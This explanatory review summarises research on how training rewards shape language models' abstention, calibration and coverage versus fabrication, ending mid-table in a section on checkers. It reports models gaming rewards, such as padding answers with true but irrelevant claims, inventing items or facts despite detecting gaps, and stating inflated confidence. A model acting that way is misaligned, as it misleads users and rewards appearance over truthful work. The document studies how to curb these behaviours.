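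The study probably overstates both how much reinforcement learning reduces abstention and how well the corrective training restores it. It counted an abstention only if the model put the exact phrase "I don't know" in its answer box, so a model that explained in its own words what was missing counted as answering. It also included no answerable factual questions, so a model that abstains on 99% of the unanswerable ones may have learned to abstain on factual questions in general. About 13% of o3-mini's edits failed a manual check, so the training probably rewarded abstaining on some solvable problems, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

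### Reasoning models do not all get worse

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers usually train them on mathematics and code. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared such models with their non-reasoning versions on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The results depended on the training. Four models that were fine-tuned on worked examples before reinforcement learning became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning mostly got worse, and one fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Models that only imitated a stronger model's reasoning also lost accuracy on average.

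*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, among other pairs, and reached the opposite conclusion, finding much more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. A later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), treats the effect of the full training sequence as unsettled.

Yao and colleagues reported accuracy, which doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. A model can gain accuracy and make more errors simply by abstaining less, as o3 did compared with o1. The other study counted untruthful answers and false judgments instead. Both studies compared finished models that differ in more than the reward, so neither can isolate the reward's effect.

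### Scoring an abstention above an error

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of training that differed only in the reward. Both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. One also gave −1 for an abstention, while the other, which the paper calls TruthRL, gave 0.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, the right-or-wrong reward gives every answer −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. With TruthRL, the abstentions score above average, so the model learns to abstain more on similar questions.

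The table shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order, averaged over four sets of factual questions and rounded. The models answered from memory or with retrieved documents.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 32 / 53 / 15 | 37 / 63 / 0 | 31 / 21 / 49 |
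| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 39 / 47 / 15 | 48 / 50 / 2 | 38 / 15 / 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |

The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention in all four cases. Errors rose in three and fell in the fourth, where Llama used the documents to turn many errors into correct answers. Training can make a model both less likely to abstain and more capable, and the error rate depends on which effect is larger. This may help explain why studies of reasoning models have conflicting results.

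TruthRL produced 6 to 10 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the right-or-wrong reward, but also 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. If the two versions otherwise answered alike, only about 12% to 22% of the right-or-wrong version's extra answers were correct, so many of them were little better than the archivist's guesses, which had a 10% chance of being right.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes how often guesses must be right to earn as much on average as abstaining. The results below are for Llama with documents, on one of the four sets.

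| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for saying "I don't know" from 0 to 0.5 removed about ten answers per hundred, of which roughly six were correct. This is consistent with the model dropping answers that were between 50% and 75% likely to be right. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed mostly errors. Developers can therefore use the reward to adjust how often a model answers, at least when each model trains with a single setting.

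TruthRL also avoided a common side effect of teaching models to abstain, which is that they stop answering questions they could get right. An older method trains the model to imitate the response "I don't know" on any question it got wrong in all 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83% of them. The TruthRL model abstained on 3% and solved 85%.

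### When a penalty makes a model refuse everything

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of reward can keep a model from learning to answer. Suppose a model answers a question with probability P, and answering earns m points on average, where m can be negative. The expected score is P × m. Training adjusts an internal number that controls P, and a small change in that number changes the expected score at a rate of P(1 − P)m. This rate approaches zero as P does, even if answering would earn points, so a model that never answers gets no training signal to start.

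Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should prevent such a collapse. But Che and colleagues prove that the standard penalty's corrective effect contains the same factor, P(1 − P), so it weakens at the same time.

When answering everything would lose points on average, the model learns to abstain on the many questions it can't answer. Because the same parameters control its decisions on all questions, it also stops answering those it can. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median probability of answering questions the model mostly knew fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The collapse didn't happen when Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than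 6,000 steps.

Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions to produce this result. They suggest that TruthRL avoided it because its penalty was only 1 and its training questions were probably easier on average. TruthRL's results suggest that collapse isn't inevitable. When answering from memory, Qwen would have lost points if it had answered every test question, but it still answered about a third of them.

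A larger penalty may not make a model more careful either. GRPO divides each group's scores by how much they vary. If a group contains one wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, the scores vary nine times as much with a penalty of 9 as with a penalty of 1, so the division cancels out the larger penalty. Once answers become rare, the model therefore trains as if the penalty were 1, and training favors answering whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

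### Rewarding honest confidence

Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question in training and state how confident it is. Whoever uses the model can then discard answers below a chosen level. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model this way. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is:

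c − (q − c)²

Suppose the archivist's model gives 1931 as the designer's birth year, and that answer has a 10% chance of being correct. If the model states 10% confidence, it scores 0.01 points on average. If it states 90%, it scores −0.63 on average. Stating the true chance always gives the best average score for an answer, and answers more likely to be correct score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with accompanying paragraphs and removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

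| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the other tasks, the right-or-wrong reward barely changed accuracy but made the model more overconfident. The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task, with little loss of accuracy.

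A model's confidence can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% confidence for every answer and be perfectly calibrated. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model trained with the confidence reward was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Its confidence scores are useful, but filtering answers by them would still let many fabrications through.

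Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the more direct method of stating a different confidence threshold in each training prompt and penalising errors accordingly, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. In these preliminary runs, the model hardly responded to the threshold and abstained too much even when errors carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence instead, and averaged the penalty rule over all possible thresholds. When every threshold is equally likely, this gives the same reward that Damani and colleagues used.

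A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics solved 39.5% of very hard problems, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training. Its confidence also separated right from wrong answers better, scoring 90% on the same measure, up from 79%.

Some of this carried over to SimpleQA, where the model had no special training. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, which Wu and colleagues describe as on a par with much larger models. But its accuracy there was under 6%, so an error of 0.46 implies that it still claimed to be about 50% sure on average. Those confidence levels would badly mislead a reader, though less than before.

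### Do models use their confidence when they decide to answer?

These rewards can reduce fabrication only if a model has some internal sign of what it doesn't know. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether such signs influence abstention. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA, first without an option to abstain and then with one. The probability the model assigned to its chosen answer in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second far better than the question's difficulty did.

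GPT-4o didn't use this signal very efficiently. Without the option to abstain, it answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With it, the model abstained on 56.6% of them, and accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. About 60% of the answers it withheld would therefore have been right. The prompt explains some of the abstentions, because it included a false warning that some questions had no correct option.

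To test cause and effect, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. They compared its activity on questions where it was confident with its activity on questions where it was not, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

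This shows that an internal signal can change whether a model answers without changing much of what it knows. The evidence that this signal is confidence in the answer is weaker, because the researchers counted the model as confident when it strongly preferred its best answer to the option of abstaining. The signal therefore partly reflects willingness to answer. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence.

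### Do open models obey a stated threshold?

A model can have a signal and still be unable to apply a rule to it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of four small open models a scoring rule that set how sure they had to be before answering. Some prompts also included an instruction to reply with only their answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often they abstained as the required confidence rose from 50% to 90%.

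| Model | Rule alone | Rule and "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% → 68% | 97% → 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% → 5% | 95% → 94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% → 3% | 82% → 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% → 8% | 92% → 94% |
| Average of all 12 versions | 24% → 19% | 93% → 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect on abstention when the line was included, and slightly reduced it when the line was left out. The models were mostly responding to the wording, so an evaluator who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that they were following the rule.

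Abstention had little room to rise above 93%. But with the extra line, four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and a higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also ran a test in which models didn't have to judge how likely they were to be right. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Some larger models did better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but on ordinary questions it still abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold.

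Applying the threshold outside the model sometimes worked better. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted its response into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept only the answers above the threshold. A 50% threshold kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, only 7% of questions were answered. But when Moon calibrated the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another about more obscure subjects, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than abstaining on everything.

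Training didn't reliably solve the problem either. After Moon trained OLMo 3 on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 1% of questions when the threshold was 75%. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%.

These results may not apply to the strongest models, since the four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally responded to a stated penalty, although too weakly.

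### When the right option is missing

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested whether newer commercial models abstain when a multiple-choice question has no correct option. Their benchmark, ArcticAbstain, has 194 questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question has one version that includes the correct option and another that replaces it with a wrong one. Both versions include "I abstain from answering". Choosing any other option when the correct one is missing counts as a false commitment.

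| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option missing | False commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
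| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for just two models, Astra and Fable 5.1. The false commitment rates mostly reflect how readily each model abstains on any question.

A model that doesn't know the correct answer can't notice when it is missing from the options, which limits how much abstention could rise. But lack of knowledge can't explain all of the results. The published scores imply that Sol chose the correct option about 57% of the time when it was present, far more often than chance. When the correct option was missing, Sol abstained only 2% of the time, so it must often have chosen a wrong option on questions it had answered correctly when the right one was available.

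A multiple-choice format may encourage models to pick the closest option, and the researchers supplied the false answers, so choosing one isn't quite fabrication. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, and some of the "wrong" options may be defensible. The result still complicates the advice to add an escape value to every form. GPT-5.5 used one reliably in Usman's test, where the evidence was plainly absent, but these models often ignored one when several plausible answers were available.

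### Two causes of the same invented answer

A model that enters 1931 for the designer's birth year may have taken the year from someone else's biography, with no internal sign of the error. Or it may detect that it lacks the information and enter a year anyway, because its training or the form favours an answer. These two failures need different remedies, even though they produce the same entry.

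An escape value or a reward for abstaining can help when the model detects that something is missing. Shi and colleagues' results fit this case, since a modest change in the training mix quickly restored abstention. So does the earlier test of GPT-5-mini, which made far more errors when told to guess. The most direct example is Barali and Paudel's Qwen3.5-9B, whose reasoning usually mentioned the shortage of items before it padded the list.

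When a model misjudges what it knows, allowing it to leave blanks does little, because it doesn't detect the gaps in its knowledge. A stronger penalty for wrong answers would tend to make it abstain more often without improving its choice of when to abstain, so it would also withhold many correct answers. It needs better information, which could come from a search tool, an external check of its claims, or training that compares its confidence with the truth. But training can also make the problem worse. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only by reinforcement learning, or only by imitation, had partly lost the internal information about their own uncertainty.

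Moon's results suggest a third possibility, that a model has a usable confidence signal but can't apply the user's rule to it. Software outside the model can then set the threshold, as long as someone has checked the model's confidence on similar questions.

To help tell these cases apart, the archivist can ask the model in a separate conversation how likely each entry in the completed form is to be correct. Low confidence in 1931 would suggest that the model had some sign of the gap when it filled in the field. High confidence is harder to interpret, because models often overstate their confidence even when their internal signals are more accurate.

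### From short questions to long reports

The internal signals probably matter for long answers too, since a report consists of many small claims that a model may or may not know. The rules for abstaining don't transfer as easily, because the model has to decide whether to abstain on each claim rather than on the whole reply. A history of the footbridge with 20 claims, each 95% likely to be right, will probably contain an error. A model that answered only when it was at least 50% sure the whole reply was right would therefore withhold the history, although almost everything in it is true.

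Wu and colleagues tried this with mathematics. Their model wrote its solution in steps and stated its confidence in each one, but the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Using the lowest confidence among the steps as the confidence in the whole solution worked best. When one right step was compared with one wrong step, the model was more confident in the right one 79% of the time, up from 62% before training.

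The method relies on the fact that a wrong step in mathematics usually makes the final answer wrong, so the final answer provides some evidence about every step. In a report such as a history of a bridge, a wrong birth year makes nothing else wrong, so someone would have to check each claim separately.

Abstention is also harder to notice in a report. When a model answers a short question with "I don't know", the reader can see that information is missing. If the model leaves the mayor's speech out of a long history, the reader has no sign of the omission, much as when an agent doesn't mention a missing file. Training that only discourages unsupported claims would reward leaving the speech out as much as saying that the information is missing.

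## Can a reward ask for coverage without paying for invention?

A model rewarded only for accuracy can avoid unsupported claims by saying less, as the grounding-only training described earlier showed. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports an extreme case, in which one of the training methods it reran cut biographies from an average of 274 words to 3. The resulting model had the highest precision of any tested on biographies, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer. It had learned to be brief by imitating short answers rather than from its reward, but a reward based on precision would not have corrected it.

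### Fewer errors by saying less

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a milder version of this problem in two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. During training, a long answer earned 1 point if a judge found every claim supported, and 0 otherwise. To keep answers detailed, the researchers deducted up to 0.2 points from those that gave little information.

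That deduction was probably too small. A bare answer that is certain to be right scores 0.8, while a detailed one scores 1 if it has no errors and 0 if it has any. The detailed answer therefore scores higher on average only if it has more than an 80% chance of being free of errors. If each claim is independently 95% likely to be right, an answer can make at most four claims and still meet that condition.

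The table shows the average number of claims per answer before and after training, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracy.

| Test set | Qwen: correct | Qwen: unsupported | MiMo: correct | MiMo: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Biographies from memory | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
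| LongFact questions | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

Training removed many unsupported claims, but also many correct ones. The largest proportional loss of correct claims, 45% for Qwen and 58% for MiMo, came when the models had a document to work from. Lack of knowledge can't explain this loss, because the facts were in the document. In the biographies, most of the claims that disappeared were false. Qwen also made more correct claims in the biographies, but this gain may not be reliable, because a second version of the training lowered correct claims to 2.7.

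Wang and colleagues tried two stronger incentives for detail. The first rewarded an answer if a judge found it more informative than the original model's answer. This barely changed the number of claims. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer, whether or not they were true. It made answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy on all three test sets.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

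Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reward detail only when evidence supports it. If an answer makes T claims and a fact-checker finds support for F of them, the reward is:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards supported claims, and each one adds less than the last. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much the reward depends on detail and on the judge's preference.

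The reward includes a judge because a model can score well on the other two terms with true statements about something else. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then added many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on sample answers, then trained it with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

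| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

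Here, rewarding precision alone did not make the model say less. The model added true statements that were less relevant to the question, and its win rate fell. One reason it added statements may be the 1 in the denominator, which gives longer answers the slight advantage noted earlier. The researchers rewarded their main model for precision and relevance and gave the detail term no weight.

Comparing that model with the last row shows that the high weight on detail added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones per answer. Precision fell by only one point, so the share of unsupported claims hardly changed even though their number rose.

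Reruns by other researchers have had mixed results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the training with about 11% of the original steps. The number of supported claims fell, and precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual questions, compared with about 20 points on each in the original study. Such a short run can't refute the original result. The paper also reports that 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and presents this as reward hacking. However, the rate was between 36% and 46% for every method that produced long answers, so this run doesn't show that the reward caused the irrelevant claims.

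### Paying only for answers with no error found

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a search program picks the most relevant passages, and a language model compares them with the whole answer. The answer gets a reward of 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

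An extra claim can never raise this reward, because it only adds another chance of a contradiction. The model has a reason to keep detail only because a separate penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original model, which already writes full answers. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the model switched to short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

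With a suitable penalty, the method cut the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests, the model's score went from 54.7 to 53.9. When the reward was instead the share of supported claims, the score fell to 42.2.

That comparison may make the binary reward look better than it is. The researchers say they stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any test of general usefulness, which helps explain why the binary reward model's scores held up. The rule doesn't seem to have worked the same way for the other model, which lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

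In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained several models with both rewards and found little difference. They used an F1 score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, counted up to a target.

| Model | Original | Share of supported claims | No contradiction found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
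| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Their own method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then build its answer from the reliable steps. It does not reward coverage. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 71.8 and Qwen3-8B's to 69.1. After further training, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6 with answers 63% shorter than before, so much of what it left out was apparently unsupported.

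Wang and colleagues also gave the point only to answers with no errors, but they removed the penalty for moving away from the original model. Removing it may help explain why they lost so many correct claims. Their judge was also stricter, because it required support for every claim instead of looking for contradictions.

### How FORK scores each sentence

Ryu and colleagues developed a reward called FORK to correct the one-sided rubric rewards described earlier. A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings, headings and transitions. A grader then matches each criterion the answer meets to the units that help meet it.

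Each criterion has one credit, split equally among the sentences that help meet it. A sentence that repeats a point earns only part of a credit, while one that helps meet several criteria can earn more than one. The grader chooses a cutoff for the answer, and sentences with credit at or above it count as necessary. The grader also marks a whole sentence incorrect if it contains a single false claim.

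FORK defines precision (P) as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, which is stricter than the usual definition. It combines this with the rubric coverage (R) in a weighted harmonic mean:

(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

When β is 1, this is the ordinary F1. A higher β gives more weight to coverage.

Suppose the archivist's rubric again has five equal criteria: the designer, opening date, cost, length and residents' reaction. A model writes the following history, and the grader sets the cutoff at 0.75:

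| Sentence | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the designer and gives the opening date | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats the opening date | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Gives the cost | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the length | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Quotes invented remarks by the mayor | 0 | No | No |

Precision is 3/5 and coverage is 4/5, so F1 is 0.69. Leaving out the mayor's remarks raises it to 0.77. A reward for coverage alone would give both versions 0.8.

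FORK can still reward an invention that meets a rubric criterion, because false sentences count towards coverage. Suppose the model replaces the mayor's remarks with an invented reaction from residents, and the grader accepts it as meeting that criterion. Coverage rises to 1. Even if the correctness check marks the invention as false, F1 is 0.75, compared with 0.77 without it. When β is 1.25, a setting Ryu and colleagues also tested, the answer scores 0.79 with the invention and 0.78 without it.

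### What FORK changed

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with FORK and several other rewards. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, compared each trained model with the original to produce a win rate, and separately rated factual correctness from 1 to 7.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Factual correctness | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 4.90 | 2,432 |
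| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.77 | 9,195 |
| Coverage with two added criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.76 | 8,457 |
| FORK, with β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 4.81 | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three-quarters of the standard reward's gain in coverage and more than doubled its precision. FORK's factual correctness rating was far better than the standard reward's but slightly below the original model's, so it mostly prevented the damage from coverage training rather than making the model more truthful. Still, its answers were 45% longer than the original model's, so an almost unchanged rating is a reasonable result.

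Much of the improvement over the standard reward came from cutting unnecessary text. The conciseness rating was 4.49 with FORK and 1.14 with the standard reward. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained with the standard reward answered, signed off as "Qwen", and then answered again several times.

The difference was smaller in science, where the standard reward had done less damage. FORK's win rate was 61.5%, compared with 38.6% for standard coverage, and its precision was 45.1%, compared with 33.5%.

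### Why a rule against fabrication did so little

The row with two added criteria shows the results of an obvious fix, adding a rule against fabrication to the rubric. One criterion required every part of the answer to be necessary. The other required that "every claim is correct and supported, with nothing fabricated, misleading, or overconfident". Compared with the standard reward, precision rose by about two points and the win rate by about one, but the factual correctness rating did not improve.

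One likely reason is that the new criterion has little weight. A model that fails it can make up the loss by meeting one more presence criterion, as it can with the error checks already in these rubrics.

Like those checks, the new criterion is all or nothing, so a long answer will probably fail it. An answer with 40 claims, each independently 95% likely to be right, has only about a 13% chance of passing. If all the answers in a training group contain an error, they all fail, so the criterion doesn't reward an answer with one error over an answer with ten. FORK avoids this by checking every sentence, so each false one can lower the score.

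Giving more weight to criteria about avoiding faults didn't solve the problem on its own. When Ryu and colleagues tried it, precision was 24.2% and the win rate was 8.5%. A language model chose the new weights, so larger ones might have had a larger effect. Another method added new criteria at every training step by comparing the model's current answers with its original ones. It reached a precision of 26.8% and a win rate of 10.6%.

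Asking a grader for one overall preference between the new answer and an original one worked much better. It gave a win rate of 65.4%, close to FORK's, and a precision of 47.5%. But coverage rose only to 27.5%, about half of FORK's gain.

### Asking only for what the model can supply

A rubric can require facts the model has never learned. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its coverage target from the model's own correct answers.

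The researchers ask the original model each question eight times and split its answers into claims. They check the claims against Wikipedia, keep the supported ones, and remove duplicates and unimportant details. The remaining claims become the checklist for that question. They also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true without searching.

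The reward is a weighted sum. One part measures how many checklist facts the answer states correctly, and another measures how often it is right when it mentions one. A third is the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims, including those not on the checklist. Smaller parts cover general quality, format and length.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B changed with different parts of the reward. The paper measures coverage by counting supported claims against a fixed target. LongWiki questions require long answers about Wikipedia subjects.

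| Factual reward | LongWiki: coverage | LongWiki: precision | LongFact: coverage | LongFact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 68.5% |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 72.9% | 67.2% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 63.3% | 79.3% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 70.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding truthfulness alone severely reduces coverage. It did on LongWiki, but coverage rose slightly on LongFact. Rewarding the checklist alone barely lowered precision, perhaps because that reward also penalises errors about the listed facts. Combining the two rewards gave better results than the original model on all four measures.

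In principle, this method removes the pressure to supply facts the model hasn't learned. If none of its eight attempts gives the designer's correct year of birth, the checklist won't include it. But a lucky guess can put the year on the checklist. A model that picks at random from ten plausible years each time has a 57% chance of giving the right one at least once in eight attempts. Wikipedia would then confirm the year, and the checklist would include it as if the model had learned it. A stricter version could require the model to give the same answer in several attempts.

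The method also ties the model to its original knowledge. Li and colleagues accept this because they want the model to express what it already knows rather than learn new facts. This constraint would suit a research agent less well, since the agent's job is to find things the model doesn't know.

### Clinical notes with a known source

An AI scribe has a more natural target, which is what the doctor and patient said. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, used GPT-4o to extract the claims from each conversation. Coverage is the share of those claims that the note contains, and precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. The reward is the F1 score of coverage and precision.

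This reward gives a scribe no reason to write "lungs clear" when nobody mentioned the lungs. The finding isn't in the list of wanted claims, so adding it lowers precision and can't raise coverage, while leaving the physical examination section blank carries no penalty.

Training improved both scores for Llama 3.1 8B. On conversations similar to the training ones, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and coverage from 64.6% to 69.2%. On a separate set, ACI-Bench, precision rose from 88.6% to 90.8% and coverage from 65.2% to 69.7%. Coverage could rise here without reducing accuracy because every wanted fact was in the conversation.

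These results rely heavily on automatic checking. GPT-5 compared the notes written before training with those written after, and preferred the later ones for completeness and brevity. It counted fewer hallucinations in the later notes, but its preferences on factual accuracy were almost evenly split. The paper's abstract still lists factuality among the qualities on which preference improved.

### Adding, multiplying and harmonic means

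All of these rewards need some way to balance coverage against accuracy. *LongRLVR* (2026), which trains models to pick relevant passages from long documents, points out that a reward for recall alone would encourage a model to select every passage. The formula that combines coverage and accuracy determines how far a strong score on one can make up for a weak score on the other.

| Answer | Precision | Coverage | Simple average | Product | Harmonic mean |
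|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Very short and accurate | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Long and padded | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

A simple average gives the three answers the same reward, so a model can improve whichever score is easier to raise. The product and the harmonic mean give the balanced answer the highest reward.

A product or harmonic mean also gives more reward for improving the weaker score. Suppose precision is twice as high as coverage. A small gain in coverage then adds as much to a simple average as an equal gain in precision, but it adds twice as much to a product and four times as much to a harmonic mean. If coverage is twice as high as precision, the same ratios apply to gains in precision.

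Ryu and colleagues tested this by training with a simple average of FORK's two scores. Coverage was lower than with the harmonic mean (26.2% compared with 32.5%), and precision was slightly higher (55.3% compared with 53.2%). Increasing β to 1.25 gave 35.8% coverage and 49.0% precision, matching the standard reward's coverage with almost twice its precision. Increasing β to 2 lowered precision to 43.6% without raising coverage further.

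None of these studies trained a model on the plain product of coverage and precision, so its effect in practice remains untested. FORK does use multiplication at the sentence level, since a sentence counts only if it is both necessary and correct.

Adding the scores can work if the weights are suitable, as Li and colleagues showed. *From Refuse to Richness* also got good results from a weighted sum. But suitable weights depend on how easily a model can raise each score, and that may change during training.

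A cutoff can prevent extreme trade-offs between coverage and accuracy. Jhaveri and colleagues tried giving no reward to any note with an F1 below 0.6. Training then took two passes through the data instead of three, but the final scores were nearly the same.

None of the three formulas fully prevents guessing. If a clinical note has a score of 0.78, adding any claim that is more than about 39% likely to be right will raise that score on average, by the F1 rule explained earlier.

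### What each reward needs from its checker

Measuring coverage requires a list of what a good answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds its list from documents retrieved for the question, while the methods above use rubrics, conversations or the model's own verified claims. Accuracy requires a separate checker, and the mistakes it can make depend on the design.

| Reward | How it checks accuracy | What it can miss |
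|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Searches the web for each claim | True claims with little written about them |
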